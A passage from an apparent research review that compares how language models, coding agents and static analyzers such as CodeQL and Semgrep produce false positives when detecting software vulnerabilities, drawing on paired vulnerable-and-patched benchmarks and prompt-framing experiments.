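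An earlier study has neither limitation, though its models are much older. In *Beyond prompting*, Hinrichs, Iannone and Scandariato (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 77 vulnerable Java methods and their 77 fixed versions. They assigned no role and let the models answer freely. They phrased the same question in ten ways, then inverted each phrasing to ask whether the code was free from vulnerabilities. One researcher, helped by a labeling tool, spent 350 hours working out which answers meant "vulnerable".

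The table shows five of the 20 phrasings, each given to GPT-3.5 without step-by-step instructions. The rates exclude answers that gave no clear verdict.

| Request | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Do vulnerabilities exist in the following code?" | 98.6% | 90.4% |
| "Does the code below contain vulnerabilities?" | 63.4% | 56.3% |
| "Does the code below have no vulnerabilities?" | 89.0% | 81.3% |
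| "Check the code below for any vulnerabilities" | 85.3% | 87.7% |
| "Check the code below if no vulnerabilities are present" | 59.7% | 47.9% |

The first two requests mean the same thing and sound equally calm, but their false positive rates differ by 34 points. Inverting the question raised both the detection rate and the false positive rate for one phrasing and lowered both for another, so a reassuring question did not reliably make GPT-3.5 more cautious. Across all 20 phrasings, the published counts imply 1.1 extra false positives for each extra correct detection, with a correlation of 0.96. This is close to what Shahriar and colleagues found with a different language, different models and a different answer format.

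Hinrichs and colleagues judge the phrasings mainly by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On a balanced test, a model that calls everything vulnerable gets an F1 of 0.67. GPT-3.5's best F1 without step-by-step instructions was 0.68, from the first request in the table, which also produced the most correct detections. Choosing a prompt by F1 on a balanced test can therefore favor the one that makes the model flag the most code.

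Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help. GPT-3.5's average F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.61, and for one phrasing it gave contradictory answers on 42 of the 154 methods when the question was inverted. Hinrichs and colleagues also tried three direct phrasings with two newer models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, which had a precision of 0.49 to 0.55.

The scoring may explain some of the variation between phrasings. An answer that the code "might" be vulnerable counted as "vulnerable", and speculative questions tended to produce such hedged answers. GPT-3.5 also changed some answers between identical runs, so differences of a few methods mean little.

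### Models that can tell the two apart

Both experiments are limited because their models could barely tell vulnerable code from its patched version. If a model rates both as equally suspicious, any change in its threshold must move recall and the false positive rate by about the same amount, and precision on a balanced test must stay near 0.5. The one-for-one trade and the flat precision therefore both result from the models' weak ability to distinguish the two.

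In these experiments, models that were poor at telling code with violations from code without them improved little when the prompt asked for violations. The request could have helped by leading them to check things they had skipped. The experiments cannot show how much the same wording would hurt a model that already tells the two apart well.

Signal detection theory predicts a different trade for such a model. Suppose that its d′ is 2, and that alarming wording makes it more willing to flag without changing d′:

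| Willingness to flag | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 50% | 2% |
| Low | 69% | 7% |
| Middling | 84% | 16% |
| High | 93% | 31% |

Going from very low to low raises recall by 19 points and the false positive rate by about four, while going from middling to high raises recall by nine points and the false positive rate by 15. An alarming prompt could therefore be worthwhile with a cautious model that discriminates well, but not with a model that already flags freely. Even a four-point increase, though, would mean hundreds of extra false alarms in the earlier program of 10,000 functions.

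The closest test of this prediction is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best discrimination of the eight models under the neutral request, though its d′ was only about 0.55. Asking for violations raised its recall by five points and its false positive rate by 14. If its d′ had stayed the same, the false positive rate would have risen by about ten points, so the wording may also have slightly reduced its discrimination, but a difference of that size could be chance.

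Models distinguished buggy code from correct code better in a related task that tests correctness rather than security. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked models whether short programs met a written requirement. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, GPT-4o rejected 97.6% of the buggy programs and 26.2% of the correct ones when it had to answer only yes or no. When the prompt also asked for a short explanation after the verdict, it rejected all of the buggy programs (four more than before), but also 58.5% of the correct ones (53 more).

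GPT-4o had to give its verdict first, so the explanation could not have influenced it. The request alone seems to have made the model stricter. Since GPT-4o already caught nearly every bug, almost all the extra rejections were of correct code, as the theory predicts for a model that flags code readily. With the same request, Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed, and Mistral Small 3.1 rejected fewer programs, both correct and buggy.

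## Tests on vulnerable code and its patched version

A model's apparent ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code depends on which safe code it is tested on. Code that parses images and moves data around in memory tends to have more flaws than code that looks up the name of a colour, so a model can do well on a mixed collection just by recognising risky kinds of code. This doesn't work when the model is tested on vulnerable code and its patched version, because both do the same job in nearly the same lines. The fix may be a single length check, and to judge both versions correctly, the model has to notice the check and work out what it prevents.

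Pairs also expose a model that flags everything. Such a model has perfect recall and, on a balanced test, 50% accuracy, but it gets no pair fully right.

### Four outcomes for each pair

Ding and colleagues introduced pair scoring in 2024 with PrimeVul, the collection that Shahriar and colleagues later used in their framing experiment. The model judges the vulnerable and patched versions separately, so each pair has one of four outcomes. The last column gives an invented result for ten pairs.

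| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Patched version | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | flagged | cleared | 3 |
| Both flagged | flagged | flagged | 5 |
| Both passed | cleared | cleared | 1 |
| Reversed | cleared | flagged | 1 |

This model flags eight of the ten vulnerable versions (3 + 5) and six of the ten patched ones (5 + 1). Its recall is 80%, its false positive rate 60% and its pair score 30%.

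When the model flags both versions of a pair, recall and the false positive rate rise equally. The gap between the two rates is therefore the share of pairs the model gets right minus the share it reverses, here 30% minus 10%. A pair score means little without the share of reversals, because tossing a coin for each version would get 25% of pairs right and reverse another 25%.

Early models did worse than random guessing. According to Li and colleagues, GPT-4 with step-by-step instructions got 12.9% of PrimeVul's pairs right and flagged both versions as vulnerable in 54.3%. On the 15 real flaws in Ullah and colleagues' test, it got 13% right.

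### Pair scores for models and agents

A function on its own may not contain enough information to judge it. Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, tested whether models do better when they can see more of the program. Their benchmark, JitVul, has 879 pairs from PrimeVul and keeps the whole repository for each version. They compared three setups:

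- The model alone sees only the function.
- The model with added context also sees up to five related functions, which either call the function or are called by it. A program picks them by similarity of text.
- The agent decides for itself what to read. It can look up a function's callers, the functions it calls and the full code of any of them, and it can repeat this until it is ready to answer.

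The basic prompt tells the model to act as a security researcher, so these results include an expert role. The table shows the share of pairs that GPT-4o got right.

| Setup | Basic prompt | Step by step | Worked examples | Steps and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1.0% | 15.0% | 4.4% | 17.6% |
| Added context | 1.0% | 18.7% | 2.4% | 18.8% |
| Agent | 17.6% | 19.1% | 18.9% | 18.9% |

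With the basic prompt and no context, GPT-4o got one pair in a hundred right. Its F1 score was still 0.66, its highest across the 12 conditions, because it flagged almost all the code as vulnerable.

The most common failure was flagging both versions as vulnerable. Models without tools did this in roughly 40% to 95% of pairs, depending on the model and prompt, and most agents did it in 35% to 50%. Agents built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B often failed to follow the required format, and those runs defaulted to "safe". The best pair score in the study was 20.2%, from an agent using GPT-4o-mini.

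Yildiz and colleagues conclude that agents are better at telling the two versions apart. The pair scores alone don't establish this, because reversed pairs generally became more common as the scores rose. The paper also reports precision of about 50% for every method. If the GPT-4o agent's precision with the basic prompt was exactly 50%, its F1 of 0.58 implies that it flagged about 68% of the vulnerable functions and the same share of the patched ones, and reversed as many pairs as it got right. If its precision was 52%, it got about 18% of pairs right and reversed about 13%. Agents clearly flag less code than a model with the basic prompt, but any improvement in telling the versions apart is small.

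Reading code beyond the function under review can help, as one case shows. A function received the name of a capture device over the network and opened it without checking whether the name was a web address, which let an attacker make the server contact other machines. The patch rejects web addresses. GPT-4o alone flagged both versions for a buffer overflow unrelated to the flaw. The agent looked up the function's caller, flagged the vulnerable version for poor input validation and cleared the patched one, citing the new check.

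However, the agents did not examine the two versions equally closely. With GPT-4o-mini and the basic prompt, the agent used its tools an average of 5.85 times for vulnerable functions and 1.79 times for patched ones. Some of the differences between its verdicts may therefore come from how closely it examined each version.

### Seeing both versions at once

*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 got 90.8% of 200 PrimeVul pairs right, far above the other pair scores. The figure is correct, but it comes from a different task. The model saw both versions together and labelled them in one answer, whereas in JitVul it judged each without seeing the other.

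Gao and colleagues also tested the same models on single functions from PrimeVul. The false positive rates below are calculated from their published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Model | Recall, single functions | False positive rate, single functions | Both right | Both flagged | Both passed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 43% | 90.8% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 36% | 80.3% | 13.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
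| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 44% | 73.3% | 18.0% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 87% | 25.6% | 72.4% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 50% | 12.8% | 0.5% | 79.3% | 7.4% |

GPT-4.1 flagged 43% of safe functions when it saw them one at a time. Comparing two versions is much easier because anything suspicious in their shared code applies equally to both. The model only has to decide which version is worse, and a version with an extra check is usually the fixed one. GPT-4.1 can evidently recognise a fix when the unfixed code is beside it, but an auditor reading a program for the first time has no such comparison. The 90.8% is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms the model would raise in such an audit.

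Even when shown the vulnerable and patched versions side by side, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged both in 72% of pairs. Llama 3.3 passed both in 79% of pairs, although it flagged half of the safe functions when shown them one at a time. The task format therefore changed how often Llama flagged code as much as any wording did in the earlier experiments. Every prompt here included a security-expert role, so there was no comparison without one.

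### What models learn from safe code of another kind

Some researchers fine-tune models, or train them further, on labelled code and report much lower false positive rates. In *The Semantic Trap*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined what such models learn. They fine-tuned five open models of seven to eight billion parameters on each of two training sets. One combined vulnerable functions with their patched versions, and the other combined vulnerable functions with unrelated safe ones. They then tested every model on both kinds of data. The prompt assigned no role and allowed only a one-sentence verdict.

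Each cell gives the range across the five models, with recall first and the false positive rate second.

| Training | Tested against patched code | Tested against unrelated safe code |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1–55% / 1–52% | 1–54% / 1–61% |
| Vulnerable and patched | 62–77% / 55–64% | 66–80% / 69–80% |
| Vulnerable and unrelated | 90–97% / 87–94% | 80–84% / 20–22% |

The bottom row explains much of the disagreement between published error rates. The same models flagged about a fifth of unrelated safe functions and about nine tenths of patched ones. A developer using them would keep getting warnings about most functions after fixing them, even though the first result suggests a usable tool. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned which kinds of code tend to be vulnerable, such as memory handling, rather than what makes particular code vulnerable.

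The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. Both datasets use the same vulnerable functions, yet the models trained on unrelated code had a recall of at most 84% on one test and at least 90% on the other. If Huang and colleagues split each dataset into training and test parts independently, a model could have trained on the vulnerable function in a test pair, which would make it more likely to flag the nearly identical patched version.

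Training on pairs removed the shortcut but did not produce a good detector. The models trained this way still flagged more than half of the patched functions, and on unrelated code their recall was about the same as their false positive rate. Without fine-tuning, two of the five models flagged only around 1% of the code, whether vulnerable or safe.

A vulnerable function and its patched version can differ by a single line, as with one flaw in the database system PostgreSQL. A loop copies incoming data into a buffer and should stop at the requested length, but the vulnerable version doesn't reduce the remaining length after each read, so it can write past the end of the buffer. The patch adds the missing subtraction, `len -= res;`. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B still called both versions vulnerable.

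Huang and colleagues also altered the test code without changing what it does, for example by renaming parameters or adding blank lines and code that never runs. For pairs with an out-of-bounds write, these edits lowered the recall of the models trained on unrelated code by 12 to 22 percentage points and their false positive rates by 12 to 24. The models flagged less code but were about as good at telling the two versions apart, the same kind of effect that rewording the prompt had.

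### Missing context and stricter scoring

Li and colleagues argue that tests on isolated functions make models look worse than they are. Their example supports this. GPT-4o wrongly objected to a patched function because it had not seen a helper that shuts the program down. To test the argument, they collected the functions, macros and type definitions that each function depends on. On average, this context was about eight times as long as the function itself.

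The study tested 13 models on 400 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. With isolated functions and ordinary scoring, nearly all the models had a precision between 0.50 and 0.55. With context and a new scoring method, the best models' precision approached 0.8. DeepSeek-R1 judged both versions correctly in 37% of pairs and judged 67% of all functions correctly, while all the models flagged both versions in only about 10% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1's figures imply a recall of about 47% and a false positive rate of about 13%.

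Context was not the only thing that changed. The prompt also described the type of weakness to look for and marked the lines where it might be. In addition, the strict version of the new scoring treats flags differently:

- A flag on vulnerable code counts only if the explanation identifies the known flaw. GPT-4o judged the explanations, and a human check of 99 judgements agreed with 91 of them.
- A flag on patched code counts as a false positive only if the model claims that the known flaw is still there. If it objects to something else, the test tells it to ignore that issue and look again, up to four times.

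This scoring is reasonable for testing whether a model understands a particular fix, since it doesn't count unrelated warnings as errors, and some of those may be true. But it also leaves out unrelated warnings that are false, which a developer would still have to read. The 13% rate therefore isn't comparable to the 28% to 91% that Shahriar and colleagues found on patched functions, where they counted any flag as an error.

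It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from context. In JitVul, adding five related functions left GPT-4o's pair score with the basic prompt at 1%, but the functions were chosen by text similarity, a much cruder method than tracing what the code depends on. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini gained less than five percentage points in accuracy when it used about five times as much text to reason. When they made a smaller model keep reasoning past its first answer, its recall fell because it became less likely to flag anything.

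### Whole files under five framings

Another way to supply context is to give the model a whole file, as Alexopoulos and colleagues did with 250 pairs of files from CrossVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities and their fixes. They removed three vulnerable files that were damaged, which left 497 files. The flaws were cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser), SQL injection, and reads or writes outside a buffer. The median file had 707 lines, and the median patch changed five.

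Six models judged every file under five prompt framings. One was neutral. The others weakly suggested that the code might contain vulnerabilities, strongly stated that it contained a specific type, weakly suggested that it was secure, or strongly stated that specific types were absent. Each cell of the table gives recall, then the false positive rate if every flag on a patched file counts as wrong.

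| Model | Neutral | Perhaps vulnerable | Named flaw present | Perhaps secure | Named flaw absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% / 97% | 98% / 98% | 98% / 98% | 74% / 73% | 4% / 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% / 93% | 94% / 91% | 98% / 96% | 95% / 90% | 79% / 66% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% / 95% | 96% / 96% | 98% / 98% | 95% / 92% | 54% / 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68% / 68% | 44% / 43% | 83% / 82% | 15% / 13% | 9% / 5% |
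| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% / 96% | 98% / 96% | 97% / 90% | 96% / 92% | 76% / 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% / 88% | 96% / 91% | 97% / 92% | 94% / 87% | 89% / 71% |

With the neutral prompt, five of the six models flagged at least 88% of the patched files. Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged fewer, but it flagged the same share of vulnerable files. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with a rate eight points higher for vulnerable files than for patched ones. But it must have flagged both versions in at least 84% of pairs, so it can't have judged both files correctly in more than about 12% of them.

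These rates are higher than most of those for single functions, and the length of the files is probably one reason. Hypothetically, if a model wrongly flagged 5% of safe functions and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 87% of files made up of 40 safe functions. Rates for files therefore can't be compared directly with rates for functions, even when both come from patched code.

Only Haiku's two rates could change much when the prompt suggested a flaw. They changed by almost the same amount, falling 25 points after the weak suggestion, even though it hinted at a flaw, and rising about 14 points after the strong statement.

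### Why models flag patched code

A model might flag a patched function because it overlooks the patch or because it judges the patch inadequate. To distinguish these causes, Li and colleagues read explanations from DeepSeek-V3 and from DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering. They looked at patched functions that one model had classified correctly and the other had wrongly classified as still vulnerable.

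DeepSeek-V3 overlooked the patch in six of its 16 errors, and DeepSeek-R1 in two of its 21. In the remaining cases, the model mentioned the patch but decided it did not solve the problem, usually after a mistake in its reasoning. Six times, DeepSeek-R1 first reached the correct conclusion and then changed it. The sample is small and leaves out functions that both models got wrong, but it suggests overlooking the patch is not the main cause of the errors.

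A patch can also cause a false alarm by giving the model something to criticise. Yildiz and colleagues describe a function that checks web addresses before redirecting a user. The vulnerable version rejected control characters but let backslashes through, which attackers could use to send the user to another site. The patched version rejects both. GPT-4o cleared the vulnerable version, describing its check as good practice, but flagged the patched one for checking only for control characters and backslashes, even though the vulnerable version checked only for control characters.

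Alexopoulos and colleagues provide the largest hand-checked sample, with 240 flags on patched files, 40 from each model, all given under the neutral prompt. They judged 181 (75%) to be false and sorted those by cause.

| Cause | Share of false flags |
|---|---|
| The model missed a check or sanitising step in the file | 40% |
| It made a false claim about what the code does | 39% |
| It assumed that an attacker controls a value | 19% |
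| It flagged a risky function by name, without considering its use | 13% |
| It missed a protection that the software framework provides | 9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some flags had several causes. In one file, GPT-4o-mini missed a bounds check because the project had written it as a custom-named macro. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 reported an integer overflow in ImageMagick, an image-processing program, where the code multiplies a width by a height. Its report treated the multiplication as happening before the conversion to a larger number type, but in C the conversion comes first, so the overflow it described could not happen.

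Missing context probably doesn't explain most false positives, because the most common causes are mistakes about code the model was given. More code won't help when a model misses a check in the file or misunderstands a C expression. Context from outside the file could help a model recognize framework protections and avoid some wrong assumptions about attackers. Missing context may matter more in tests on isolated functions, which show less of the program than whole files do.

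### When the flag is right

The other 59 flags, a quarter of the sample, described real defects that were unrelated to the known vulnerability and that the projects later fixed. The "safe" label on a patched file means only that developers repaired one flaw, and a 700-line file may well contain another.

The models differed greatly in how often such flags were right. For Claude Opus 4.5, 23 of 40 were right (57.5%), compared with 36 of 200 (18%) for the other five models together. One of Opus's real findings was in OpenJPEG, an image library, where a program read text into a fixed-size buffer without limiting the text's length.

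False positive rates based on labels are therefore upper bounds, and for a strong model they can be far above the true rate. Opus flagged 88% of the patched files. If 57.5% of those flags were right, about 37% of the patched files received a false warning and about 51% a true one. For the other five models, the same adjustment lowers the average false positive rate only from about 90% to 74%. These estimates are rough because the hand-checked sample weighted each type of flaw equally and the full collection did not.

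Opus may have recognised some of the code instead of working out what was wrong with it, since the later fixes were public and could have been in its training data. The models saw no file or project names, but Alexopoulos and colleagues could not rule out that they recognised the code itself. The share of true warnings could be lower on new code. Both Claude 4.5 models date from late 2025, and later models may have different rates, given how much Opus differed from the others.

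Li and colleagues' scoring errs in the other direction. It never counts a warning about a different flaw as a false alarm, even when the warning is wrong, so its result is closer to a lower bound on false alarms. Finding the actual rate requires checking each warning by hand.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Scoring only the labels also overstates recall. Alexopoulos and colleagues compared the models' explanations for every correct verdict on a vulnerable file with the real patch. Under the neutral prompt, the share of wrong explanations ranged from 46% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 71% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For every model except Opus, most of the explanations described an issue unrelated to the known vulnerability.

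Some of those issues may also have been real defects, as some were in the patched files, but a developer would not have learned about the known flaw from them. If only correct explanations count, Opus found the known flaw in about 52% of the vulnerable files, not 96%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found it in about 41%, not 97%.

The effect of framing also looks different when counted this way. When the prompt said that specific types of flaw were absent, Sonnet's recall by labels fell by 22 percentage points and its rate of flagging patched files fell by 41. But its explanations were right more often (58.5% compared with 42.4%), so it found the known flaw in about 44% of files, slightly more than without that statement. For Opus, the share rose from about 52% to 55%. Both models appear to have dropped many irrelevant warnings without losing real findings.

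The same wording worked badly with GPT-4o-mini, which flagged only nine of the 247 vulnerable files and explained the flaw correctly in eight, so it missed 97% of the known flaws. The Claude results also don't show that reassurance alone improves an audit, because a prompt that denies a specific type of flaw tells the model which type to check for. An auditor starting on unfamiliar code doesn't have that information.

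## Comparisons with static analyzers

When a language model flags patched code, it has often misinterpreted a check in the code it was given. Static analyzers instead produce false positives by applying the same rules to every project, including projects the rules don't suit.

### How an analyzer reaches an alarm

An analyzer's rule for injection flaws usually has three parts. A source is a place where outside data enters the program, a sink is an operation that such data could abuse, and a sanitizer is a step that makes the data safe. The analyzer raises an alarm when it finds a route from a source to a sink without a sanitizer on the way. This invented Python code looks up a user by name:

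```python
name = request.args["name"]
if not only_letters(name):
    abort(400)
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

The first line is the source and the last is the sink. A visitor could try to change the database command by sending a name that contains a quotation mark, but the check in between rejects anything except letters. If the analyzer's rule doesn't list `only_letters` as a sanitizer, it raises a false alarm everywhere the project relies on that check. A language model can read the code of `only_letters`, but it can also ignore the check and flag the last line because joining text into a database command looks dangerous.

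CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer, turns a program into a database and runs queries that can trace data through the program. Semgrep mainly matches patterns in the code's structure, which is faster. Both also have rules that don't involve outside data, such as those for memory that a program never releases.

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran CodeQL on gpac, a multimedia project. One CodeQL rule flags code that uses a returned pointer without first checking whether it is null (points to nothing). CodeQL gave 6,345 warnings about null pointers, but 4,827 of them concerned functions that never return null under the project's own conventions. These false positives all came from one missing fact about the project. A language model in the same study falsely reported a null pointer because it mistook a variable called `new` for newly allocated memory.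 That error came from misreading one piece of code and wouldn't necessarily recur elsewhere.

Analyzers also over-report by design. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng et al., 2026) explains that they consider more program behavior than is possible, to avoid missing flaws, and that they simplify difficult features such as external libraries. Some of their warnings therefore describe execution paths that the program can never take.

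### Files in which reviewers had found a defect

*An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models and five analyzers on 534 files from the OpenStack and Qt projects, in each of which human reviewers had found a security defect. The researchers read each response and recorded whether it identified the known defect, reported only other defects, or gave nothing useful. The last category included answers that found no defect.

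Only one of the five main prompts assigned a role. It asked the model to act as a code reviewer for the project, not as a security expert or attacker, and it also added the project's name. The table shows the results for the two best models. The middle column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Model and prompt | Known defect found, at least in part | Only other defects reported | Nothing useful |
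|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic | 8.5% | 33.6% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4, reviewer role | 8.6% | 28.5% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, basic | 11.9% | 55.3% | 32.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reviewer role | 9.1% | 64.8% | 26.1% |

When given the role, DeepSeek-R1 reported other defects more often and found the known defect less often, while GPT-4 reported other defects less often and found the known defect about as often as without it. The direction of the effect depended on the model, as in the older role experiments.

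The analyzers at least partly identified the known defect in at most 1.2% of files, and produced nothing useful for 78% to 98%. But the test suited them poorly because they analyzed each file alone, so CodeQL couldn't trace paths between files as it is designed to. Also, 65% of the Python defects were race conditions, which are hard to find without running the program.

The models clearly found more of the defects that reviewers had identified than the static analyzers did. Whether they also raised more false positives is unknown, because no file was known to be safe and Yu and colleagues did not know the projects well enough to confirm the other reported defects. A developer would still have had to check those defects, and more than half of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained no others.

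### Small programs full of flaws

For *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, Gnieciak and Szandala (2025) prepared ten C# projects with a total of 63 vulnerabilities. GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 had average F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.80, while SonarQube, CodeQL and Snyk Code scored between 0.26 and 0.55. The models did better because of higher recall, but their output was noisier, and DeepSeek V3 had the highest share of false positives of all six tools.

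Each project was only 3,500 to 5,500 characters long, with one vulnerability for every 560 to 870 characters. Precision is bound to be higher when vulnerabilities are this common, so these scores are a poor guide to false alarms in ordinary programs.

*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) used 26 larger Python applications, again deliberately made vulnerable for teaching or hacking contests. They contain 676 labelled vulnerabilities and 120 traps, which are places that look dangerous but are safe. In one trap, a login function passes a user's input to a database library that already handles it safely. To count as a match, a report from any tool had to name the right file, an acceptable type of weakness and a line within ten lines of the labelled code.

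The main score is F3, which weights recall nine times as heavily as precision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best general model with 51.7 out of 100, and Semgrep was the best rule-based analyzer with 17.7. Claude's F3 and its F1 of 60.9 together imply a recall of about 50% and a precision of about 78%. Semgrep's F3 implies a recall of 16% to 18% for any precision above 15%. Semgrep therefore missed most of the flaws, but almost nothing can be inferred from its F3 about how many false alarms it raised.

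Pellew and Raza sell their own scanner, Kolega.Dev, which ranked first on F3 with 73.0 but scored 52.4 on F1, behind Claude. The two scores imply a recall of about 81% and a precision of about 39%, so about three in five of its reports were wrong by the benchmark's labels. Pellew and Raza argue that F3 suits high-risk software because a missed flaw can do far more harm than a false alarm. That is a reasonable choice for some buyers, but F3 is a poor measure of false positives.

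Both comparisons probably also overstate the models' performance, because many of the deliberately vulnerable applications are public teaching material and a model may have seen descriptions of their flaws during training.

### A test suite built for analyzers

The OWASP Benchmark contains 2,740 short Java test cases, 1,325 of them safe, written to measure how well analyzers separate vulnerable code from safe code that resembles it. In *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models (about eight billion parameters each) on this benchmark. The prompt called the model "an expert static analysis tool" and allowed no reasoning or explanation.

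| Model | Training on vulnerable code | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | about 3,100 C and C++ samples | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | about 70,700 C and C++ samples | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 3,100 C and C++ samples | 98.3% |

Without extra training, Llama flagged every vulnerable case and all but eight of the safe ones. Qwen's recall was 83.0%, but its d′ was only about 0.24. More training made Qwen worse, and after training on the larger set it flagged every safe case. Its F1 did not reflect this decline, staying between 0.64 and 0.69 throughout.

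Qwen's errors varied by type of flaw. Before extra training, it flagged 99% of the safe cases for SQL injection and all of those for command injection (outside input that runs as a system command). It flagged none of the safe cases for insecure cookies, but found only 8% of the vulnerable ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models react to familiar names and phrases. In support, the false positive rate of the version trained on 3,100 samples fell from 86.6% to 58.3% when it received the code as a syntax tree, which spells out the code's grammatical structure.

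The paper treats the untrained models' high false positive rates as a basic trait of current code models. The experiment can't support such a broad claim, because it tested two small models that had to answer without reasoning. It also didn't run any analyzers, so it can't rank the models against them. It does show that a model can flag nearly everything even when the prompt names an expert tool.

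### Whole projects

In the best direct comparison, Li, Jiang and colleagues ran two coding agents (OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6) and four static analyzers on entire projects. All the tools looked for the same eight types of flaw in C, C++ and Java, except where an analyzer had no rules for a type. The agents' prompt defined the eight types, which made their task easier than an open search.

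The researchers first ran the tools on project versions with 265 known vulnerabilities. They then ran them on recent versions of 24 projects or parts of projects, including Linux, Jenkins and Keycloak, without knowing in advance what vulnerabilities these contained. The first two columns below combine the published counts for the known vulnerabilities. The last two give the share of reports judged false in the recent versions.

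| Tool | Recall, known flaws | Precision, known flaws | False-report rate, C and C++ | False-report rate, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 62% | 46% | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Code | 72% | 31% | 74% | 82% |
| CodeQL | 14% | 3% | 86% | 77% |
| Semgrep | 3% | 0.3% | 100% | 93% |
| SpotBugs (Java only) | 15% | 2% | – | 86% |
| Clang's analyzer (C and C++ only) | 0% | 0% | 86% | – |

The precision figures are probably too low for every tool, because a correct report on a vulnerable file counted as false if it described a flaw other than the known one.

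Codex did best on every measure except recall. Claude Code found more of the known flaws, but in the recent projects most of its reports were false, and on Java its false-report rate was slightly higher than CodeQL's. So a developer can't assume that an agent will raise fewer false alarms than an analyzer. Codex made 32 tool calls per reported warning and Claude Code made 21. Li, Jiang and colleagues think Codex's extra checking helps explain the gap, but the agents also used different models, so the cause remains uncertain.

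Codex gave only 44 warnings across all 24 projects, of which 35 were judged real. Claude Code gave 131, of which 28 were judged real. In the sample of CodeQL's warnings, 125 were judged real, more than half of them from gpac, and 704 were not. On gpac, all four of Codex's warnings were judged real, but so were 72 of the 300 sampled CodeQL warnings, which shows that a tool with few false positives can still miss much of what a noisier one finds.

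One weakness of the study is that Codex also labelled the warnings, including its own. The researchers checked up to five true and five false labels for each tool and project and agreed with 94% of them. Since Codex never gave more than six warnings on a project, this check should have covered all of its reports. That makes bias less of a concern, although reviewers who see a label may be inclined to agree with it.

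### Different tools, overlapping mistakes

Li, Jiang and colleagues also assigned one main cause to each of 5,896 false positives. The table shows the most common causes for three of the tools.

| Main cause | CodeQL | Semgrep | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistook harmless code for a source, a sink or another risky point | 16% | 49% | 42% |
| Overlooked how other functions or files affect the code | 36% | 27% | 19% |
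| Overlooked a check, a sanitizer or a cleanup step | 9% | 17% | 18% |
| Followed a route that the program's conditions rule out | 20% | 0% | 3% |
| Misunderstood the order in which the code runs | 16% | 5% | 15% |

By this count, Claude Code's mistakes are closer to Semgrep's than either tool's are to CodeQL's. But mistakes with the same label can have different causes. Semgrep mistakes harmless code for a risky point because a pattern is too broad, while a model does so because it has misunderstood the code. In the text editor Vim, for instance, a model treated two versions of the same function, written for different operating systems, as if one program could call both.

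The causes also suggest different remedies. When the researchers told the tools which functions allocate and release memory in each project, CodeQL's recall for memory leaks rose from 6% to 56%, and Codex's from 68% to 90%. An engineer can correct an analyzer's rule once and change its results everywhere, which isn't possible with a model's misreading, although a better model may not repeat it.

Codex cost $5.38 per project and took about 15 minutes, while Claude Code cost $9.67 and took about 13. The fees come to about $3.70 for each Codex report judged real and $8.30 for each one from Claude Code. CodeQL averaged 21 minutes and Semgrep less than one, with no model fees. Some specialised tools that combine models with program analysis cost far more than the agents, up to $1,248 for one project. Reviewers' time matters more than the fees, since at ten minutes per warning, one person would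 need over 1,000 hours to check everything CodeQL reported on gpac.

### Models as filters of an analyzer's alarms

Developers can also use a model to judge the alarms an analyzer raises. Du and colleagues tested this at the Chinese technology company Tencent, on 433 alarms from the company's own analyzer, of which reviewers had judged 328 false and 105 real. The alarms concerned null pointers, access outside a buffer and division by zero, so some of the real ones may have been bugs without being vulnerabilities. Developers there spend about ten minutes on an alarm, and a second person spends another ten if the first judges it false.

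The table gives the range across four models: GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1.

| Method | False alarms removed | Real alarms kept |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 26–52% | 62–84% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 24–40% | 76–94% |
| Prompt with examples | 43–72% | 59–83% |
| Model given the surrounding code (LLM4SA) | 84–96% | 65–86% |
| Model given the conditions on the route (LLM4PFA) | 94–98% | 75–88% |

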